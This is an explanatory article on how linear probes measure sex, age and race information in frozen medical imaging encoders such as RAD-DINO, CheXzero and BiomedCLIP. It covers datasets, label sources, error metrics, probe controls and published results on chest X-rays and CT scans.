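# Demographic information in frozen medical imaging models: linear probes for sex, age and race

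## Frozen medical image encoders and the patient labels used to test them

A medical image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding, a representation or features. Developers train small classifiers on embeddings to detect disease. A linear probe, which is a simple statistical model, can also use embeddings to predict a patient's sex, age and, less accurately, the race recorded in the hospital's files, even though nobody gave the encoder these facts in training. Diagnostic models also miss illness more often in some groups of patients than in others. A popular explanation is that the models detect these characteristics and that this skews their diagnoses. Testing that explanation requires understanding how encoders work, where the patient labels come from and how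 errors are counted.

### From a radiograph to a diagnosis

RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder that Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues presented in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), shows how an encoder turns an image into an embedding. The software scales a radiograph to 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. A network with 87 million adjustable weights turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, then mixes information between patches layer by layer. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them. Its 768 numbers at the last layer are the embedding of the whole image. None of these numbers is labelled or reserved for a particular property, such as heart size or age.

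The diagnostic classifier on top can be very small. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

An encoder is "frozen" when its weights stay fixed while developers train a classifier on its embeddings. Logistic regression on a 768-number embedding requires learning 769 values. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 133 diagnostic models this way from 13 public encoders, with a separate logistic regression for each encoder and finding. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers also adjust the encoder's weights for the new task.

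Reusing an encoder greatly reduces the computation and expert labelling needed for a new task. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the retinal encoder RETFound, which took two weeks to train on eight data-centre graphics processors. Fine-tuning it for a new task with 1,000 images took about 1.2 hours on one smaller processor, and fitting a regression to stored embeddings takes less computation than fine-tuning. RETFound needed only 10% of the labelled training data to outperform competing models at predicting heart failure. But reuse also passes whatever information an encoder puts into its embeddings to every classifier built on them.

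### Ways to train an encoder

Encoders differ mainly in their training task. In self-distillation, as used in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher, process different pieces of the same image. The student receives several crops, the teacher receives large views, and each converts its input into probabilities over a set of categories with no preset meaning. The training loss, −Σ p_t log p_s, shrinks as the student's probabilities p_s approach the teacher's p_t. A second loss does the same for single patches hidden from the student but not from the teacher. Training updates only the student directly; the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Oquab and colleagues trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) credits DINOv2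 as the first self-supervised method whose general-purpose features could compete with those learned from images and captions. RAD-DINO starts from DINOv2's weights and continues training on 838,000 chest X-rays.

Contrastive training also compares pieces of one image, but it compares them with other images too. To train some of their own encoders this way, Lotfinia and colleagues cropped each radiograph twice at random, flipped some of the crops, and trained the network to give the two versions similar vectors while keeping them apart from the vectors of the other radiographs in a batch of 256. Google's REMEDIS, an earlier medical example, combined contrastive training with prior training on 300 million labelled everyday images. According to *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, REMEDIS cut the number of labels needed to adapt an eye model to an outside dataset by 93%.

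To train RETFound, the software hides 75% of a retinal image, the encoder processes the squares that remain visible, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the rest. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* reports that the software hides 85% of the image, the encoder produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted image and the original. Zhou and colleagues trained one encoder on 904,170 colour photographs and another on 736,442 cross-sectional scans, both after initial training on everyday images.

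Hospitals also store a written report with nearly every radiograph, and image-report matching uses these pairs to train encoders. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (2022), Tiu, Talius and colleagues trained CheXzero on 377,110 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. One network encodes the image as a vector and another encodes the text. Training makes the two vectors more similar when the image and report belong together and less similar when they do not. In *BiomedCLIP* (2023), Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied the method to 15 million figures and captions from scientific articles. Pérez-García and colleagues argue that matching to text may teach the network to ignore anatomy that no report mentions, because radiologists write "No cardiopulmonary process" for many healthy chests that look quite different from one another. They expected such encoders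 to hold less information about sex and age than RAD-DINO does, and their measurements matched this expectation.

Training with disease labels is the older approach and the natural comparison. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network that outputs one score per disease. During training, errors in these scores change weights throughout the network. Removing the last layer of such a network also leaves an encoder, but one trained to predict disease. Because disease varies with age and sex, the encoder could hold demographic information for that reason alone, so results from label-trained networks do not necessarily carry over to self-supervised ones.

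### Where the patient labels come from

Much of the evidence on chest X-rays comes from three public collections. One is from Boston (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-CXR*, 2019), one is from Stanford (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, *CheXpert*, 2019), and one is from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list how each hospital recorded sex and age.

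| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Boston | Stanford | Bethesda |
| Years | 2011–2016 | 2002–2017 | 1992–2015 |
| Images | 377,110 | 224,316 | 112,120 |
| Patients | 65,379 | 65,240 | 30,805 |
| Sex | self-reported | assigned by clinicians | self-identified |
| Age | at first admission | at examination | at examination |
| Race | in linked hospital records | in a later release | not available |

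None of these datasets is a sample of the general public. MIMIC-CXR covers people who had a chest X-ray in an emergency department, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness its institutes are studying.

All three collections record sex as male or female. Age is more exact, although researchers usually group it into bands of about twenty years, and an age taken at first admission will be too low for a radiograph from a later year. Race is the roughest label, a social category that someone entered in a hospital record. The NIH collection has no race labels. Neither does MIMIC-CXR itself, so researchers look the patients up in MIMIC-IV, a database of admissions to the same hospital. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found race missing for around 100,000 radiographs, because the hospital's data included it only for patients admitted to intensive care. For CheXpert, Chambon, Delbrouck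 and colleagues (2024) released race, ethnicity and insurance type along with age and sex in *CheXpert Plus*.

Each research team then makes its own groups. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, gave each MIMIC-CXR patient the race recorded most often across their admissions, because the entry can change between visits. They kept four groups: White, Black, Asian and Other. Lotfinia and colleagues used the same majority rule but kept Hispanic or Latino as a group and left out "other". All 552 of their Hispanic or Latino test patients came from Boston, because CheXpert Plus stores ethnicity separately from race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), "other" makes up 20% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 28% of the CheXpert images,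 while Black patients account for 16% and 5%.

The disease labels for these hundreds of thousands of images come from a program rather than from radiologists. Irvin and colleagues wrote the program to search each report for 14 observations and mark each one as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. "No Finding" applies when the program marks no disease as present or uncertain. Compared with radiologists who read the same reports, the program identified most observations well. It did worst on "No Finding", with an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). Chambon and colleagues later compared such labels with the judgments of radiologists who looked at the images. The best set of labels had an average F1 of only 0.44 across the 14 observations, though the comparison covered just 154 cases. Error rates calculated from these labels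 therefore measure disagreement with a program's reading of a report.

"Unseen" test patients may also have been in an encoder's training data, because the same public collections are used to train encoders and to test them. Lotfinia and colleagues found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images in the list of images used to train RAD-DINO. RAD-DINO was trained without labels for these images, but Kim and colleagues still excluded it and CheXzero from their main analysis because of this kind of overlap.

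### Counting errors

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into those with some finding on their radiograph and those with none. The counts here are invented.

| | Model output: finding | Model output: No Finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a finding | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Patients without a finding | 120 | 280 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whom the model flags (510 of 600, or 85%). The false positive rate is the share of patients without a finding whom it flags (120 of 400, or 30%). The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels healthy (90 of 600, or 15%).

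Published papers often report these numbers for the label "No Finding", which reverses the usual meaning of "positive" because the label is positive when the patient is healthy. A false positive is then a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, and the false positive rate, 90 of 600, is the underdiagnosis rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write this rate as P(Ŷ = 1 | group, Y = 0), where Y is the true "No Finding" label and Ŷ is the model's output. For a single disease such as pneumonia, the missed patients are false negatives.

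All these rates depend on a cut-off, the score at which the model's output switches from one answer to the other. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC cannot be calculated from the table above, because the table can only be filled in after a cut-off is chosen. A model with an excellent AUROC can still miss many patients if the cut-off is poorly chosen.

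### The underdiagnosis finding

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared underdiagnosis rates between patient groups in all three collections and in a combined set of 707,626 images. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and used one cut-off for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the models wrongly classified patients as healthy more often when the patients were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women, who had a higher rate than white women.

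Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. If the models had simply worked badly for these groups, they should have made more errors of both kinds.

Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in CheXpert and in the combined set. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although the test set held only 37 "No Finding" images from that age group. The results for race and insurance come only from MIMIC-CXR, the one collection that had those records at the time. The researchers warned that nobody had checked whether the labelling program works equally well for all groups, and that the reports may already contain doctors' own underdiagnosis.

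But disease labels in training cannot be the whole cause. CheXzero learned from reports without any disease labels, yet Yang and colleagues found that on MIMIC-CXR it too underdiagnosed women, Black patients and adults under 40 more often. The reports come from the same doctors, so the data could still be a cause. Yang and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to CheXzero's frozen features, found that it predicted sex, age and race well above chance, and suggested that this could explain the unequal errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already cited the finding that networks can predict race from X-rays as a reason for concern.

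The usual argument is that demographic information in an encoder causes a classifier's errors to differ between groups. Kim and colleagues break this argument into three steps: the encoder captures sex, age or race; the captured information biases the prediction of disease; and the biased prediction produces the gap between groups. Each step needs its own measurement. A linear probe measures only what the embedding contains, and a classifier can leave that information unused. A classifier's errors can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the demographic information in the embedding or how the classifier uses it.

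## How a linear probe measures what an embedding contains

A linear probe is a logistic regression on frozen embeddings, like the small diagnostic classifiers described above, but it predicts a patient characteristic such as sex instead of a disease. To probe for sex, a researcher runs every image through the encoder once, stores the embeddings, and finds the weighted sum of their numbers that best separates women from men. If that weighted sum also separates the sexes in patients whose data were not used to fit it, the embeddings contain information about sex.

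### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher first divides the patients into sets, keeping all of a patient's radiographs in the same set. Kim and colleagues put 70% of patients in a training set, 15% in a validation set and 15% in a test set, with the same mix of women and men in each. If one man's images were in both the training and test sets, the probe could classify his test image correctly by matching his unusual ribcage or pacemaker to a training image. The rule is easy to break for age, because a patient's age changes between visits. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a study of tissue slides, split the data by patient for sex and race but by case for age group, so slides from one person could be in more than one set.

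The researcher then standardises each number in the embedding by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both come from the training set alone, so that no information from the test images enters the fitting. Standardising puts all the numbers on one scale, which matters because the penalty introduced below applies equally to all weights.

The probe turns the standardised embedding z_i of image i into a probability p_i that the patient has the attribute, using the same formula as the diagnostic classifiers. Fitting finds the weights w and constant b that minimise a loss L:

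L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [a_i log p_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ w_j²

Here a_i is 1 if the patient has the attribute and 0 if not, and n is the number of training images. The first part of the loss is largest for confident mistakes. A probability of 0.99 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.01, while the same probability for the wrong answer gives a loss of 4.6. The second part, the L2 penalty, pushes the weights toward zero, and λ sets how strongly.

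The penalty is needed because a linear probe with this many weights can fit almost anything. With 768 weights and a constant, it can perfectly separate any 769 embeddings under any labels, even random ones, unless the embeddings happen to line up in an unusual way. A good fit on a small training set is therefore no evidence that the embeddings contain demographic information. A very strong penalty, however, can hide real differences, so the researcher fits the probe with several values of λ and keeps the one that does best on the validation patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, varied the regularisation strength between 0.00001 and 10 when they probed networks trained with disease labels.

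The researcher then uses the test patients for the first time, to calculate the AUROC. An interval around it should come from resampling patients. To do this, the researcher draws patients at random with replacement, takes all the images of each, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients when they compared diagnostic models. Their MIMIC-CXR test set has 44,636 images from only 11,179 patients, about four each. If all four images of every patient got the same score, an interval that treated the images as independent would be half as wide as it should be.

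This interval accounts for the random choice of test patients but not of training patients. Cross-validation gives some idea of how much the choice of training patients matters. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, divided 15,000 CheXpert patients into five parts, fitted five probes, each on four of the parts, and scored each patient with the probe not trained on that patient.

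### Age bands and race categories

Sex in these datasets has two values, so one AUROC is enough. For several categories, the probe has a set of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each category k, and turns the weighted sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j e^(w_j·z + b_j)

The usual score is the macro-averaged one-vs-rest AUROC. The researcher calculates one AUROC for White patients against everyone else, one for Black patients against everyone else and so on, then takes the plain average, so a small group counts as much as a large one. This average can hide big differences between groups. In the tissue slides, Chen and colleagues found higher AUROCs for Black and White patients than for the other categories, and the AUROC for "Other" was close to chance.

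The choice of categories also changes what the probe measures. Askari and Golnari dropped patients recorded as "Unknown" or "Other". Kim and colleagues probed only for Black versus White, which left 182,084 of their 230,697 images. Their two-category AUROC is a different quantity from a macro average over three or four categories, even on the same embeddings.

Accuracy, the share of patients the probe assigns to the right category, can give a very different impression from AUROC. About 61% of the MIMIC-CXR images come from White patients, so a program that always answers "White" is 61% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy can also be low when AUROC is high. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) reports a race AUROC of 0.878 and an accuracy of 0.471 for one probe on CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images), and concludes from this that the embeddings did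 not accurately predict race. That AUROC is far above chance, so the probe ranked patients well but assigned them to categories badly, which can happen when the cut-offs between categories are in the wrong place.

Some researchers sort patients into age bands and treat the bands as categories, as they do with race. Askari and Golnari averaged each patient's age over their images and used four bands: under 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, and 80 or over. Banding discards information, because a 59-year-old is grouped with a 41-year-old but not with a 61-year-old. The middle bands are also harder to identify because they have neighbours on both sides, and Chen and colleagues did find the highest AUROCs in the youngest and oldest groups.

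The alternative is linear regression, which predicts age in years. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, and reported R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is a patient's age, ŷ_i the predicted age and ȳ the average age. A model that predicts the average age for everyone gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Kim and colleagues' value of 0.555 is hard to picture, but their patients' ages had a standard deviation of 19.5 years, so it corresponds to a typical error of about 19.5 × √(1 − 0.555), or 13 years. Some papers give the error in years directly. It looks smaller when the patients are close in age to begin with, while R squared looks worse, so it helps to have both.

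### Why the probe is linear

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to find out what happens inside image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network trained to name the object in a photograph, a probe on the input misclassified 99% of validation images, and a probe on the last of the 16 blocks they tested misclassified 31%.

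Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so it can preserve or lose information about the photograph but cannot add any. The layers can, however, improve the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the picture file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person quickly see that there is a lion. A linear probe measures how much of the information is in a form that a weighted sum can read.

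The diagnostic classifier on top of a medical encoder is often a weighted sum, like a linear probe, so it could also use any sex or race information that the probe can detect. A logistic regression probe should also be reproducible from the same data and penalty, because its loss has no false minima where fitting can get stuck. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), a study of CT embeddings, used linear classifiers because they can detect demographic information with little risk of overfitting and without complex transformations of their own.

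A large enough neural network can learn to read sex from the raw pixels, so if someone uses one as a probe and it succeeds, the success may come from what the probe learned rather than from the embedding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this for language models. The probes had to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 categories in all) from a language model's embedding of the word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't help predict these categories, so the probe has to memorise which word got which one.

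A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network did only 0.1 points better on the real task but had a far greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced the control score to 80.6% and barely lowered the real-task score. Dropout, a common way to restrain networks by randomly switching off some inputs during training, did not reliably help.

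The criticism applies only partly to medical images. In language, probes can do well on the control task only because the same words appear in the training and test text. When medical images are split by patient, no test patient appears in the training set. A probe can memorise a random label for every training patient, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of test patients, so its control AUROC should be 0.5 whatever its size. Memorisation is therefore a smaller concern here than in language. The other concern, that a large probe does processing the encoder did not, still applies.

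*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks for assuming that random labels cannot be in the embedding. Each label is fixed to a word, and an embedding can easily contain which word it stands for. The paper uses this to explain why a probing method that looked highly selective by other measures scored 74.48% on such a task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. The message is longer if the probe needs many examples or many weights to get the labels right. Medical studies mostly use the linear probe and AUROC.

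### How many weak features make a strong probe

A short calculation shows that a linear probe can score high for race even when the embedding has no "race feature", meaning one number that is high for Black patients and low for White patients.

Suppose the values of one feature follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₀. The standardised distance is d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. Draw one patient from each group and subtract one value from the other. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

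AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. (Askari and Golnari use the general version of this formula, with unequal variances, to measure how well an attacker can tell whether a patient was in a model's training data.)

Now let d = 0.05, so the group averages differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation. The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart on a plot, and the AUROC is Φ(0.035), or 0.514. Suppose an embedding has 768 such features, independent within each group, and the probe adds them up. The differences between the averages add to 768 × 0.05 = 38.4. The random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √768, or 27.7. For the sum, d is therefore 38.4/27.7 = 1.39, and the AUROC is Φ(1.39/√2), or about 0.84.

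The 768 features together give a strong probe, although each is nearly useless on its own. Inspecting the embedding one number at a time would miss what they encode together, and deleting any ten features would barely change the result.

The calculation assumes that the probe has the right weights. In practice, training has to estimate 768 small differences from a limited number of patients, so each estimate is noisy. If the weights are the estimated differences between the group averages, and the training set has n patients in two equal groups with one image each, the distance shrinks from 1.39 to about 1.92/√(1.92 + 3,072/n), where 1.92 is 1.39² and 3,072 is 4 × 768.

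| Training patients | Distance d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 1.37 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1.39 | 0.84 |

The embeddings are the same in every row, so two studies of one encoder can report quite different scores just because one trained its probe on more patients.

The other strong assumption is that the features are independent. If all 768 were copies of each other, combining them would leave the AUROC at 0.514. Real embeddings are somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues calculated the effective rank of six encoders, which is roughly the number of separate directions in which their embeddings vary meaningfully, and got values from 5.6 to 109.4. With 109 independent directions, each would need a distance of about 0.13, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.54, to reach the same total. Each direction would still separate the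 groups very weakly. This is only a rough guide, because directions with little variation can also carry group differences.

Demographic signals can also be prominent in the embeddings of real encoders. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings of 127,118 CheXpert radiographs varied most. In one chest X-ray encoder, women and men differed visibly in each of the first four directions, and racial groups differed more than in a comparison network trained on CheXpert. A probe's AUROC does not show whether the signal consists of a few large differences like these or hundreds of small ones.

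### Controls and the errors they catch

To run a shuffled-label control, the researcher assigns the race labels to patients at random, refits the probe and expects an AUROC of 0.5. A higher value points to a mistake, such as patients who appear in both the training and test sets. All images of a patient should keep the same shuffled label, because otherwise the control cannot catch a probe that recognises patients. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of sequence models, likewise moved the labels of whole sequences together, and it repeated the shuffle ten times. On a task with two possible answers, the average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. The control probe should have the same penalty as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) matches the penalties this way and subtracts the control probe's AUROC from the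 real probe's.

That study of language models also shuffled labels only among items at the same position in a text. A medical version would shuffle race only among patients of the same hospital, to measure how much a probe could gain by identifying the hospital. In the combined test set of Lotfinia and colleagues, 1,567 of 2,082 Black patients came from Boston and 1,082 of 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. A classifier given only the hospital would separate Black from Asian patients with an AUROC of 0.76. An ordinary shuffle across both hospitals breaks the link between race and hospital, so it cannot reveal that link's effect.

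An encoder with random weights can serve as a control because its output depends on the image even though it has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits and found that the random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. If a probe reads sex from a random encoder almost as well as from a trained one, training did little to put that information in the embedding. The embedding still contains the information, so the control changes the explanation for the probe's score but not the score itself. Lotfinia and colleagues included a random encoder in their comparison of diagnostic models for a similar reason.

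A **nonlinear probe** can detect information that a weighted sum cannot extract, so it guards against wrongly concluding that the information is absent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared three kinds of probe on encoders trained to match images with reports. For race, the linear probe failed on some encoders where a small neural network did well. A probe that looks up the most similar training images was near chance on almost all the encoders.

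The larger probe does not always win. Askari and Golnari fitted a linear probe and a network with 256 hidden units to the same CheXpert patients:

| Encoder | Attribute | Linear probe AUROC | Neural network AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 | 0.853 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 | 0.804 |
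| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 | 0.998 |

A network of this kind can imitate a weighted sum, so when it scores lower than a linear probe, the cause must be how it was fitted rather than missing information. The linear probe's settings also affect its score. Elsewhere in the same paper, linear probes with a weaker penalty, longer training and no extra weight for rare categories scored 0.78 instead of 0.746 for age from BiomedCLIP, and 0.68 instead of 0.704 for race. Differences of two or three hundredths between papers are therefore not worth interpreting.

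Very sick patients have many radiographs, so if every image counts equally, the score mostly reflects those patients. To correct for this, researchers can pick one image per patient at random or weight each image by one divided by the patient's number of images. Kim and colleagues did both when measuring the statistical links between patient attributes and findings, but not for their probes. The ranking of these links had a correlation of 0.76 with the original when they used one image per patient and 0.96 when they used weights. Askari and Golnari instead averaged all of a patient's embeddings before probing. This also counts each patient equally, but it removes some of the noise in single images, so it probably makes the attribute easier to predict than from one radiograph.

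A probe trained to predict age may be detecting disease instead. In the breast tissue that Chen and colleagues examined, patients aged 20 to 34 made up 10.2% of all cases but 30.3% of those in a group dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump. A model that recognises fibroadenoma can guess that the patient is young and often be right. To control for this, they sorted cases into clusters with similar written diagnoses and calculated the AUROC within each cluster. Across 25 organs, the AUROC fell by an average of only 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. Their models were attention networks, which are larger than linear probes, applied to frozen features, but the control works the same way for both.

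They also matched cases during training, using small groups that shared a diagnosis cluster and differed in the attribute. The average AUROC for sex was then 0.697, compared with 0.822 when they only balanced the numbers of women and men. Nearly all of this fall came from the change in training method rather than from matching on diagnosis, since training with groups formed without regard to diagnosis gave an average of 0.702.

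Pérez-García and colleagues fitted their demographic classifiers only to about 60,000 MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays whose reports noted no findings, which removes most visible disease as a clue. Yang and colleagues, in their study of CheXzero, chose 480 radiographs with equal numbers in every sex, age and race group. When Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared the errors of diagnostic models in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, they resampled the test set to correct for race imbalance and for differences in age and disease frequency between groups. These methods can match groups only on recorded characteristics, so body size, the type of X-ray machine and the reason for the visit can still differ.

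**Test images in the encoder's training data.** Splitting the data by patient keeps the probe from training on its test patients, but the encoder may already have trained on their images. Among the test images used by Lotfinia and colleagues, RAD-DINO had trained on 40,828 of the 44,636 from MIMIC-CXR and all 29,318 from CheXpert. It was trained without race or sex labels, so it cannot have memorised them. But a network may represent images it has trained on more distinctly than new ones, and then a probe would do better on these collections than on a new hospital's patients.

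RAD-DINO was trained on CheXpert images from both the patients used to train the probe and those used to test it, so these images alone can't show how much the overlap affects the probe's scores. Askari and Golnari treat RAD-DINO's CheXpert scores as an upper bound for an encoder of its kind. Measuring the effect requires images outside the encoder's training data. One way to do this would be to probe a second version of RAD-DINO, which Pérez-García and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR alone, using CheXpert images.

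### What a high score and a chance-level score license

If a linear probe separates Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.84, a narrow confidence interval and clean controls, we can conclude that a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers ranks a randomly chosen Black patient above a randomly chosen White patient 84% of the time, for new patients from the same population. This score is a minimum for how much information about race the embedding contains, because a better probe or more training patients could only reveal more. It doesn't show which part of the image the signal comes from, and it may not hold at another hospital. It also doesn't show whether a diagnostic classifier uses the signal, which requires a different experiment.

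It also does not mean that the probe can reliably identify a patient's race. In the bell-curve example, a cut-off halfway between the groups puts 24% of each group on the wrong side. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, 19.6% of the patients were Black. With the same error rate in those patients, more than half of those the probe labelled Black would be White.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that this probe, with this many training patients, found no usable weighted sum, but the embedding may still contain the information. In the table above, a signal that can support an AUROC of 0.84 yields only 0.59 with 100 training patients, and with a small test set the interval around 0.59 could easily include 0.5. The interval therefore matters more for a low score than for a high one. An interval from 0.49 to 0.51 means the linear signal the probe found is negligible, while one from 0.42 to 0.60 is too wide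 to show whether there is a usable signal.

Even if a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on an unlimited number of patients, the embedding could still contain information about sex in a nonlinear form. For example, a feature could be 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Any linear probe of that feature would rank a woman above a man exactly half the time, but squaring the feature would separate the two groups perfectly.

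To claim that an embedding contains nothing about an attribute, a researcher needs a measure of full statistical independence. One such measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses to train classifiers that avoid sensitive information, though not on medical images. The criterion compares how similar patients are in their embeddings with how similar they are in the attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as one based on the bell curve, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are completely independent. An estimate from a finite number of patients will rarely be exactly zero, so it too needs to be compared with estimates from shuffled labels.

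## How accurately sex, age and race can be predicted from frozen embeddings

Linear probes on chest X-ray embeddings usually predict a patient's sex almost perfectly, age well and recorded race less well. The table lists the main results, which are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. All the chest X-ray scores come from linear probes.

| Encoder | Training | Test images and study | Sex | Age | Race |
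|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | scientific figures matched to captions | CheXpert, Askari and Golnari | 0.89 | 0.78 (four bands) | 0.68 (average over groups) |
| DINOv2 | self-distillation on general images | CheXpert, Askari and Golnari | 0.98 | 0.85 (four bands) | 0.76 (average over groups) |
| RAD-DINO | DINOv2, then self-distillation on chest X-rays | CheXpert, Askari and Golnari | 1.00 | 0.90 (four bands) | 0.78 (average over groups) |
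| BiomedCLIP | as above | NIH, Askari and Golnari | 0.94 | 0.72 (four bands) | no labels |
| RAD-DINO | as above | NIH, Askari and Golnari | 1.00 | 0.87 (four bands) | no labels |
| Average of six encoders | two with labels, four without | MIMIC-CXR, Kim and colleagues | 0.942 | R² 0.555 (years) | 0.83 (Black versus White) |
| CheXzero | chest X-rays matched to reports | 480 MIMIC-CXR images, Yang and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.94 (18 to 40) | 0.78 (Black) |
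| Range of six encoders | medical images matched to text | MIMIC-CXR, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* | 0.59–0.98 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.45–0.82 |
| 3D CT encoder | self-supervised | CT scans, *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* | 0.998 | error of 3.8 years | 0.878 |

The three CheXpert rows are the easiest to compare, because Askari and Golnari used the same patients and probe settings for every encoder.

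Kim and colleagues tested six encoders: four trained on everyday images (ResNet-50, DINOv2, CLIP and ConvNeXt V2), BiomedCLIP, and a DenseNet-121 trained with disease labels on the NIH radiographs. None is a chest X-ray encoder trained without labels, so their average score of 0.942 for sex probably understates how well sex could be predicted from such an encoder's embeddings. Scores for race ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

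Kim and colleagues also probed the same embeddings for illnesses in the patients' hospital records. The probes scored 0.774 for heart failure, 0.672 for anaemia and 0.588 for depression. So race, at 0.83, was easier to predict than heart failure, which often shows on a chest X-ray as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. The comparison puts heart failure at a slight disadvantage, because a patient counted as having it if the diagnosis appeared at any admission, even one after the radiograph.

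The developers of RAD-DINO tested it on sex and age themselves, but not on race. On MIMIC-CXR radiographs with no reported findings, Pérez-García and colleagues fitted linear classifiers and measured accuracy rather than AUROC:

| Encoder | Sex | Age | Weight | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 75.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| BiomedCLIP | 86.0% | 56.5% | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| RAD-DINO | 99.6% | 72.3% | 62.4% | 71.3% |

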